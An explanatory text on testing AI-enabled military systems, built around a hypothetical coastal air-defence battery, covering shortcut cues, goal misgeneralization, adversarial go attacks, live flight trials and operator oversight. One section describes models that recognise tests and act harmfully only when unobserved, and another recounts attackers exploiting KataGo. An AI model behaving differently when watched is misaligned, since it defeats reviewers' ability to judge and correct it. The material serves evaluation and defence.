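Engineers usually interpolate between test results. If a missile flies 20 kilometres at 0°C and 21 kilometres at 20°C, they can assume a range of about 20.5 kilometres at 10°C. This works because physical performance mostly changes smoothly and engineers know the main exceptions. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems cites one such exception: aircraft and shells, whose behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound.

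According to the guidebook, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes will be for most learned models. They may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges. A coastal model tested in steps of 40 metres per second could pass every test at 200 and 240 but fail undetected in a narrow band around 220. A situation can therefore be novel to the model even when it is well inside the stated operating conditions.

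Standard test planning, known as design of experiments, spreads the tests over the range of conditions and fits a curve to the results. It relies on the response being continuous, and on the variation at the test points being a fair guide to the errors between them. According to the guidebook, these methods overestimate the predictability of learned models and miss their worst behaviour, so testers should measure average and worst-case performance separately. Design of experiments may be adequate for the average, but for the worst case testers need to search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

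A model's average performance can differ greatly from its performance against an opponent. If a model fails on 1 input in 100,000, the failures barely affect its average performance, but an opponent who discovers such an input can present it every time. Formal proof can rule out failures on untested inputs, but only for fairly small models and for properties that someone can state precisely.

### Cues that nobody can see

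A model can fail on new inputs because it relies on an accidental cue, a feature that happened to go with the right answer in the training data. The snow behind the wolves was such a cue, and people could spot it once they looked. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied cues that people cannot see, such as the traces that cameras and image compression leave in a picture's pixels.

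In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned each class of object in a standard photograph collection one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed the training pictures. The share of pictures that received their class's setting varied across versions of the collection. As that share grew, the trained models became less accurate on ordinary test pictures but more accurate on test pictures compressed by the same scheme. An independent test set with the same accidental pattern as the training data would therefore have made the worse models look better.

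Such patterns also arise without tampering. In a large collection of web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The coastal camera model could learn a similar pattern if its pictures of hostile aircraft came from reconnaissance cameras and its pictures of airliners from enthusiasts at airports. Training on blurred, recoloured and grey copies made models much less sensitive to these traces, though blurring alone did little to reduce their sensitivity to traces of the camera itself.

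Robots can take their task from an accidental cue too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a simulated robot that acts on camera images and a written command. During training, certain tasks always appeared with certain camera views. When the researchers swapped the views, the basic model never completed the commanded task. It often carried out the task paired with that view in training, scoring 0.73 on a measure of this behaviour (lower is better). A reviewer who watched only the usual pairings would have concluded that the robot followed commands.

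### Equal scores, different behaviour

When a model relies on an accidental cue that improves its test score, another model from the same training process should have the same fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a different problem, *underspecification*, in which a training process can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Chance determines which of these models the developer gets.

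Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In its early days, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. In the standard model, though, the epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second.

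D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost the same, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that scored best on ordinary pictures did not reliably score best on damaged ones, and accuracy on one kind of damage was a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

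The same happened with a medical model intended for real use. The researchers trained ten versions to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth. Two versions gave similarly trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. Replacing the coastal battery's radar with a newer type could have a similar effect, and scores from the old radar would not show which version of the model would work well with the new one.

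Using a larger model does not solve this problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports tests of 194 models that match pictures to text. One task was to tell town cars from country vehicles in composite pictures, where the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could each be misleading. Each model was scored on its worst of the eight combinations of vehicle, background and object. Three models that all got between 83 and 85 per cent on a standard test scored 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent on their worst combination.

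These models differed in design and training data, so luck was not the only reason their results differed. When only model size varied, larger models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher on the standard test and 4.2 points lower on the worst combination, although individual results on the worst combination were split almost evenly between gains and losses. Careful selection of the training data was more clearly associated with good results. Reviewers of the coastal model can copy the test by trying every combination of aircraft type, direction, time of day and sensor, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. The number of combinations doubles with each added cue that has two possible values.

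### A goal that fitted only the training

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can keep all its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as well as before.

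In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so training scores could not distinguish them. Suppose that every attacker in the coastal simulator heads for the radar. A policy rewarded for protecting the whole base might learn to protect only the radar. If attackers then raided the fuel depot, the policy would competently defend the radar instead of the depot.

More varied training can help a lot. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the CoinRun levels, the policy was far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the policy to find it anywhere. But in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tested, the policy kept relying on the reward's usual location until the reward could appear across quite a large region.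 So nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that the problem is also reduced by choosing training situations adversarially, with a focus on those where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward.

The goals that a policy learns are at least partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 policies to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages. They then had each policy choose between two objects, in 276 pairings that training had not covered. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairings predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the rest. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and a preference from the first stage often persisted after the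 second.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted these preferences from the training history. Their mazes differ greatly from air defence, but the result gives reviewers a reason to ask for the whole training history, including any earlier model the developer started from, because a data card that covers only the last stage could omit the source of an unwanted goal.

Without such information, behaviour in one setting may reveal little about behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. The system has correctly learned how well each treatment works for patients with and without a certain blood-pressure condition. Doctors now want to use it for patients on a second drug that causes this condition in everyone who takes it. Bellot and colleagues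 construct two internal models of the disease that fit all the observations exactly. Their figures imply that A would succeed for 80 per cent of the new patients and B for 20 per cent under one model, compared with 40 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B under the other. Because the models favour different treatments, an observer cannot tell which one the system would choose.

They also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, with z as the new condition, the observer can be sure that the system will prefer A to B only if

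P(z and success, given A) + P(z and failure, given B) > 1

Neither term can be larger than the share of past cases in which z held. If that share does not depend on the treatment, z can pass this test only if it held in more than half of those cases. A rare or entirely new condition cannot pass.

The theorem assumes an observer who knows nothing about how the condition works, so medical knowledge or a few direct trials would allow firmer predictions. But it also assumes that the system's goal is known, which makes prediction easier. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the goal may differ from the intended one in ways that never showed during training.

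### Opponents who search for weaknesses

An enemy will deliberately create novel situations, unlike those considered so far, which arise by accident. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a go program much stronger than any human player. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. It had learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture.

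Human experts learned the trick and used it consistently against several superhuman programs. It exploited the second weakness the researchers had found. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and after they blocked this with a hand-written rule, a new search found the ring. Years of games against strong players had shown how well KataGo played on average but had revealed very little about its worst case.

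In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network. Each defence failed against a newly trained attacker. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, beat it in 81 per cent of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people could easily defend against them.

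Later experiments in other settings had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained against varied opponents in a two-player fighting game were harder to exploit, but a purpose-trained attacker still beat every one of them more than half the time. People could win fairly consistently by defending and timing their low kicks. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple retraining against known adversaries did not protect its policies well. A stronger defence worked only in a one-against-one contest where the defender knew the attacker beforehand.

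The study closest to the coastal battery case is *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which simulated drones learned to intercept or escape each other. When an opponent flew erratically or hovered, a trained drone sometimes responded badly or crashed. The paper suggests that a policy trained against only the latest opponent can lose its ability to handle earlier ones.

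The go attackers could query a copy of the system they were attacking as often as they liked. An enemy without a copy would have fewer chances to learn, but might get one by capturing a single battery.

### Two military detection tests

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above. It was accurate perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

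Simpson's 25 per cent figure comes from a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, though Air Force Times later presented it as accuracy "in real conditions". Simpson does not separate the effects of these changes or say how many images the figure covers. Air Force Times also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, for Maven, a system that identifies objects in military imagery. Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time overall, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures may well be out of date, but a reviewer should check any such system for a similar gap between its overall accuracy and its accuracy in adverse conditions.

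The other case involves Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to give infantry squads AI and autonomous systems. DARPA (2019) confirmed that it had tested the technology with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the defence analyst Paul Scharre what the Marines did, for a book that Scharre was writing. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the passages. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him as he walked.

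If the eight approaches counted as independent trials, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system detected fewer than about 31 per cent of such attempts. They were not fully independent, since some Marines worked in pairs, and Scharre warned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The result matters for a review because the Marines needed only a day and an incentive to win, without a copy of the model or any computing power.

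### When the model can tell that it is a test

A review can also mislead if the model behaves differently under test. Suppose a planning tool acts harmfully in 5 per cent of real tasks, but never when its input is recognisable as a test. If 80 per cent of the test cases are recognisable, reviewers will see harmful behaviour in only 1 per cent of all test cases. In general, if a share r of the test cases is recognisable, reviewers would have to divide the observed rate by 1 − r to get the real one, but they rarely know r.

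There is evidence that some language models register such marks. It includes the translated activations of the model in the destructive-coding test described earlier, but these alone do not prove that the model acted differently because of the marks. Reviewers can test for this by running two versions of the same task, one that looks artificial and one that looks real, and comparing the model's behaviour.

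This problem can arise even if the model has no understanding of tests. If all the simulated tracks in the coastal data lack radar noise, the absence of noise can become another accidental cue. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to invisible traces partly explains why some image models are good at telling generated pictures from real ones. A model with that sensitivity may process synthetic test images differently from the real images it will receive in service.

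The opposite mistake is just as serious. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a faulty set-up has connected it to real systems. If the model gives the testers' statement more weight than the signs that its surroundings are real, it may act as it would in a harmless exercise and do lasting damage.

The danger with a weapon is that its model could learn during exercises that firing has no consequences, and then encounter real aircraft. Labelling every test as a test therefore does not solve the problem. Reviewers should include cases with conflicting evidence about whether the situation is real, and require the cautious action in all of them. They also need to physically isolate the test equipment, because the model may misjudge where it is operating.

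### Unfamiliar cases and adversarial search

Reviewers can respond to these problems by deliberately testing the model on unfamiliar cases. They can keep whole categories, such as one type of radar or several types of drone, out of both training and tuning, then test the finished model on them. This directly measures how well the model performs on those categories. Extending the result to other categories takes more care, because the sample size is the number of held-out categories, however many tracks each one contains.

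Suppose the reviewers hold back ten types of civil drone from training and the model makes no mistake on any of them. By the zero-failure formula, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of further types would cause mistakes. To get that figure below 5 per cent, they would need to test 59 types with no mistakes. Both figures assume that further types come from the same sort of population as those held back, which is reasonable for hobby drones but not for a drone that an enemy designed to confuse the battery. Holding types back also makes the training less varied than it could have been.

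In adversarial search, software or a team of people looks for failures by changing the situation step by step, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to failure and building on them. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the automated tools for this all assume an approved simulator, so they can't find failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out. A simulator is unlikely to include Marines under a cardboard box, for example, so human teams should search too.

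A failure found by a search is certain and reproducible, but a search that finds none is only as informative as the effort behind it. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the amount of computing needed to train a successful attacker. Reviewers could similarly report the access, time and computing that their searchers had. The go experiments also show that reviewers must search again after the last repair. A defender that had learned to beat every known attacker still lost to a new one, so retesting it with the old attacks would have been falsely reassuring.

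### Detecting the unfamiliar and holding fire

If reviewers cannot test every situation, a separate monitor might detect when the model is in one it cannot handle reliably. The guidebook suggests that such a monitor could check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. Testers must then verify that the monitor can determine reliably, and in time, when the model is dependable.

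The model's own confidence is not enough, as the Air Force program showed. Disagreement between several models from the same training process may be a better signal. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of classifiers disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary pictures and 51 per cent of pictures of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. The pairs therefore agreed on 49 per cent of the unusual pictures, but each classifier classified only 26 per cent correctly. On at least 23 per cent, both gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the error.

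Suppose a monitor at the coastal battery flags 90 per cent of the untested kinds of aircraft and 1 per cent of the familiar ones, and the battery holds fire on anything flagged. The untested aircraft that still get a decision from the model fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent of harmless traffic, and the upper limit on wrongful engagements falls from 5.1 to about 0.6 per cent. This gain depends on the 90 per cent figure, which the reviewers measured on unfamiliar aircraft they chose themselves. The monitor may do worse on others. A monitor that checks only whether inputs lie within the training range will also miss the narrow band of failures around 220 metres per second.

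Holding fire shifts part of the risk to missed threats. If half the attackers in a raid are of new types, the same monitor would make the battery hold fire on about 45 per cent of the raid. An enemy who learned of the rule could make every drone look unfamiliar to the monitor. The battery could pass flagged aircraft to its operator instead, but this helps only if the operator has time and better information. For other systems, inaction is also dangerous, as when a vehicle stops on a railway crossing. Reviewers should therefore test the fallback as a decision in its own right and count its missed threats separately.

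### Narrower permitted use

The authority can also reduce the untested share by approving the system for fewer conditions. If it permits automatic fire only in weather, places and traffic that the tests covered, the model will encounter fewer unfamiliar harmless aircraft. The table applies the earlier formula to the coastal battery, assuming the worst possible result for every untested aircraft that the monitor does not flag.

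| Measure | Untested aircraft left to the model, as a share of harmless traffic | Upper limit on wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5.1% |
| Monitor that flags 90% of untested kinds | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Narrower use that cuts untested kinds to 0.5% of traffic | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Both | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The last row assumes that the monitor works equally well on the unfamiliar aircraft that remain. Those aircraft may be the hardest to flag, because the restrictions have already removed the more obvious ones.

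People can often check whether a restriction is met without relying on the model. A commander can find out whether the air route is closed or a storm is coming, but not whether the next track will contain an invisible cue. Restrictions should therefore be based on conditions the commander can observe, and the battery needs a safe way to stop if those conditions change during an engagement. Restrictions can limit the weather, location and civil traffic in which the battery is used, but the enemy still decides what to fly at it.

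## Trials of the complete system

A restriction on weather or traffic works only if the rest of the system behaves as the reviewers assumed. They gave the coastal model finished lists of measurements, and its engage outputs had no effect. In the battery, radar software compiles each list, a network carries it to a computer, more software turns an engage output into a launch, and a crew watches a screen. Suppose the identification receiver needs three seconds to obtain a friendly code, but the software sends the list after two and enters a zero for the code. In the training data, zero meant that an aircraft had no code, so the model produces an engage output for a returning friendly fighter. The reviewers would have marked that output correct for an attacker with the same measurements. The receiver, the software and the model could each have passed its own test despite this fault.

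### From simulation to live trials

Testers look for such faults by replacing simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time. The sequence for the coastal battery might look like this.

| Trial | Aircraft | Battery's computer and electronics | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated or absent |
| Hardware in the loop | Simulated | Real | Test engineers |
| Mixed live and simulated | Some of each | Real | Real or simulated |
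| Restricted live trial | Real, on agreed routes | Real | Test crew |
| Realistic trial | Real, free to manoeuvre | Real | Typical operators |

Simulation lets testers run thousands of raids, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. It also recommends that they run the system's actual software where practical, which is expensive and depends on access to the developer's intellectual property. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so simulating 10,000 ten-minute raids would take one computer 69 days.

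Simplifications in a simulator create a gap between simulation and reality. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that more of an agent's learning transfers to a real aircraft if the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons closely match the real ones. Testers should avoid relying on the simulator that the developer used for training. If that simulator adds too little noise to every radar track, the model will have adapted to the error and the test will not expose it.

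In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, engineers connect the battery's real computer and electronics to a simulated radar and aircraft. This can reveal late decisions, computer crashes and mismatched data formats. It would reveal the zero in place of the friendly code only if the simulated receiver were as slow as the real one. The equipment is costly and runs in real time, so testers get fewer runs. In test reports, the abbreviation HITL can mean either hardware in the loop or human in the loop.

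Mixed trials are called "live, virtual and constructive". Live means real people and equipment, virtual means real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means that both are simulated. Two real jets could fly past the coastal battery while a computer adds twenty attackers to the battery's radar picture, so the crew would face a large raid with only two jets in the air. Joining the parts is difficult, however, and a small timing error could make a simulated drone jump across the screen in a way no real drone would.

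Restricted live trials expose the system to real weather, radar clutter and vibration. Testers can limit the risk by using a stand-in for the final vehicle. The Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated physics to small, cheap drones, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. A small drone may not be able to carry the full computer, and it will not reproduce every interaction in the larger machine. Each run also needs a range, a safety team and working equipment, so testers may get dozens of live runs, compared with thousands in the simulator.

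In the last step, typical users operate the system alongside other units and against opponents who are trying to win. Testers discover some problems only at this stage, such as crews muting an alarm because it sounds too often. These trials take the most coordination and still leave out some of what an enemy might do.

At every step, testers can measure the gap by repeating live runs in the simulator. The guidebook advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the battery has to respond within three seconds. In simulation it takes 2.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is almost never late. In live trials the average is still 2.0 seconds, but the standard deviation is 0.9. If the times follow a normal distribution, the battery will be late about 13 per cent of the time.

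### Recording decisions as well as actions

If the battery fires at an airliner in a trial, testers cannot determine the cause from the launch alone. The radar software may have merged the airliner's track with a drone's, the model may have given a correct track the wrong score, or the launch software may have misread a score that was below the threshold. Retraining the model would fix only the wrong score. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action, and argue that testers who see only the final action cannot tell which of the three failed.

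The Department of Defense calls the recording of these intermediate steps *cognitive instrumentation* and says the record can include sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision. The record also helps reviewers identify runs that ended well by luck. If the battery held fire on an airliner because the radar had lost it, the run would look like a success in a log of actions alone.

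Such recording needs planning early in the design. The guidebook favours government-owned interfaces between components, with built-in connection points for test equipment, which testers can reuse on other systems. The equipment takes up space, adds weight and uses power, and it may produce more data than anyone can analyse. For a learned component, the data also may not explain its behaviour. The log could show that the model's score for an airliner jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 as the aircraft turned, but reviewers would still have to vary the inputs to find out why.

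### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a simpler mechanism that overrides the model at a safety limit. It does not depend on how the model works, so engineers can replace the model and keep the same protection. It also allows them to try riskier manoeuvres during trials.

A common version continually calculates what would happen if a backup controller took over. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 3,000 metres and is descending at speed *v*. If the backup takes *t* seconds to respond and then provides a steady upward acceleration *a*, the aircraft loses this much more height before it levels out:

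height lost = vt + v² / (2a)

An aircraft descending at 150 metres per second, with a half-second delay and an upward acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, loses 75 + 375 = 450 metres of altitude before it stops descending. To keep it above a limit of 3,000 metres, the mechanism has to act by 3,450 metres. If a heavy load cuts the real acceleration to 25 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 525 metres and drops 75 metres below the limit. The protection therefore depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, and that model needs its own testing.

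*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a mechanism that enforces safety limits to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of the real aircraft in September 2024. The mechanism passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. But a person was flying, and a learned agent might approach the limits in ways a test pilot would not think to try.

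The Department of Defense warns that the safety boundary is hard to define when it depends on many quantities at once. Defining it for a weapon is even harder, because no simple rule identifies an airliner whose transponder has failed. Testers should count every override by the safety mechanism as an error by the model, even when the complete system stays safe. Otherwise the mechanism could hide a decline in the model's performance until the system meets a situation the mechanism does not cover.

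### Live opponents and task-by-task approval

Adversarial testing continues in live trials, with people or software playing the enemy. The opponents can jam a sensor or send decoys while the crew is busy, exploiting weaknesses in how the components work together. The guidebook recommends repeating these attacks as testers learn more about the system. It also notes that the results depend on assumptions about the enemy and that repeated attacks wear out equipment.

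*Task-based certification* approves a system for one task at a time, much as armed forces qualify a trainee pilot to fly alone, then at night, then in formation. The coastal battery might first be certified to track aircraft, then to recommend engagements, and later to fire automatically at drones while the air route is closed. The authority could withhold approval for crewed attackers without rejecting the whole system. Each certificate needs its own conditions, measures and pass mark.

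An examiner who sees a pilot land safely in a crosswind can assume that the pilot would also avoid a truck on the runway, but testers have to check such things separately in a learned model. Tasks can also interfere with each other, as when drones and bombers arrive together and an air-defense battery has few missiles, so testers need to examine the combinations of tasks they intend to permit.

### The X-62A VISTA flights

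The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified to fly under software control and to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used it to test agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a simulated contest in 2020, an agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more, and agents from four developers flew the X-62A in December 2022.

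Several groups judged the agents before and between flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, says fighter pilots and aerospace engineers helped set the training goals and assess the behaviour. The company tested its agents in simulation, then on aircraft hardware, then in supervised flight. It expected them to win more than 90 per cent of fights they began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those they began on the defensive. The account does not give the number of fights these figures are based on.

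The Air Force Test Pilot School ran the flights, and its students helped design the tests. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, built the software that connected every developer's agent to the aircraft. It also supplied the simulated weapons and developed agents of its own. This arrangement made integration easier, but a review for fielding would need someone outside APL to check the shared software, because an error in it could affect both the flights and the scores.

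The programme enforced its flight rules at several levels. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that early simulations had no penalty for overloading the airframe and that the developers added one before the live fights. The connecting software contained training rules and safety protocols, which engineers checked before flights. A fight had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, and a separate safety trip system protected the aircraft.

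The first flights used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. Pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built this into the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

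Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* says one team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The base counted 12 flights in December 2022, shared between ACE and an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that ACE made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the month the X-62A first fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the X-62A fought the F-16.

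The Air Force reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, coming within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights.

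The X-62A flights are good evidence that the test method was safe, but weaker evidence about any one agent, because so much changed between flights. Even if a single unchanged agent had flown 21 times without needing an intervention, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 13 per cent of similar flights would need one. DARPA has kept the results of the dogfights secret. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the flights did not include real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents.

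A later project on the same aircraft, Have Remy, used simulated incoming missiles. Developers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, then moved the best through more realistic ones. Aerospace America reports that at least five reached the live stage, which consisted of about six flights in autumn 2025. The participants judged that the agents' skills had transferred to the real aircraft. However, one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. Trials have to include people because a manoeuvre that scores well in a simulator may be unacceptable with a crew on board.

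### The Navy boat trials

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a small autonomous US Navy boat out of a harbour in California when the autonomous boat's engine started. The autonomous boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy command told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

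In July, during a separate test, one boat stalled. While officials worked on the software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two other people.

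The faults reported in these accounts were in the connections between companies' products and in the way people handled the boats. None was attributed to a learned model, so a thorough review of one might have found nothing wrong. Hardware-in-the-loop tests could have checked what each boat did when a message was late, missing or unexpected. In the towing accident, a physical switch that isolated the engine would have protected people better than more training data. It is unclear from the published accounts of the collision whether the moving boat had an independent way to stop for an obstacle.

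The X-62A team had a trip system and a pilot on board who could take over at once, and it worked up to close encounters gradually. An uncrewed boat has nobody on board to notice a fault, so its safety depends more on remote controls, automatic stops and keeping people out of its way. It is still much better to have accidents in tests than in a war, provided the logs are good enough to establish the cause.

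The Navy has since expanded its trials and its orders. *Prototype Warfare* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that seven companies began taking uncrewed systems to sea for testing that summer. In September, the Navy announced contracts with three firms for 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). A Saronic boat has also rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz (Altman, 2026, *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*). The rescue demonstrates a useful capability, but one success is little evidence of how often such boats stall or collide.

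### Whether the crew notices an error

A safety pilot or operator protects the system only by recognising a mistake in time. Sparrow and colleagues cite a 2018 case in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian despite having a safety driver on board. Helmer and colleagues say many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine, but testers seldom check whether people do so or count how often people overrule a correct output.

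Suppose a model is right in a share *m* of cases. The operator corrects a share *c* of its errors, but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct outputs. For a choice between two answers, the share of correct final decisions is

m(1 − w) + (1 − m)c

Testing models without their operators can favour the worse combination of model and operator. For example, a model with 95 per cent accuracy may be hard to follow, so that its operators correct only 20 per cent of its errors and overrule 2 per cent of its correct outputs. Their combined accuracy would be 94.1 per cent. A clearer model with 90 per cent accuracy would reach 96.1 per cent if its operators corrected 70 per cent of its errors and overruled 1 per cent of its correct outputs.

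Helmer and colleagues note that testers can often recruit only tens of people. If 30 operators each face one planted error and all of them notice it, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 10 per cent of similar operators would miss it. Giving each operator a hundred errors would provide more data about those 30 people, but it would teach them to expect errors. In service, an operator may see hundreds of correct outputs before the first wrong one, so a realistic trial should include long, uneventful shifts with a rare planted error. Testers can also measure whether operators can predict the system by pausing the display and asking what it will do next.

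In ACE, researchers put sensors in the cockpits of two-seat L-29 jets to record pilots' physical responses, which might indicate whether the pilots trusted the agent. Trust is useful only if it matches the system's reliability, so the readings need to be compared with the agent's errors.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's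 competence also affected the results.

The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may differ among trained crews. The pattern still matters for choosing test operators, because a short introductory course might make cautious people overconfident. Experts who helped develop the system may catch errors in a trial that newly trained crews would miss.

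During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system used hand-written rules to classify targets, and a crew supervised it. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

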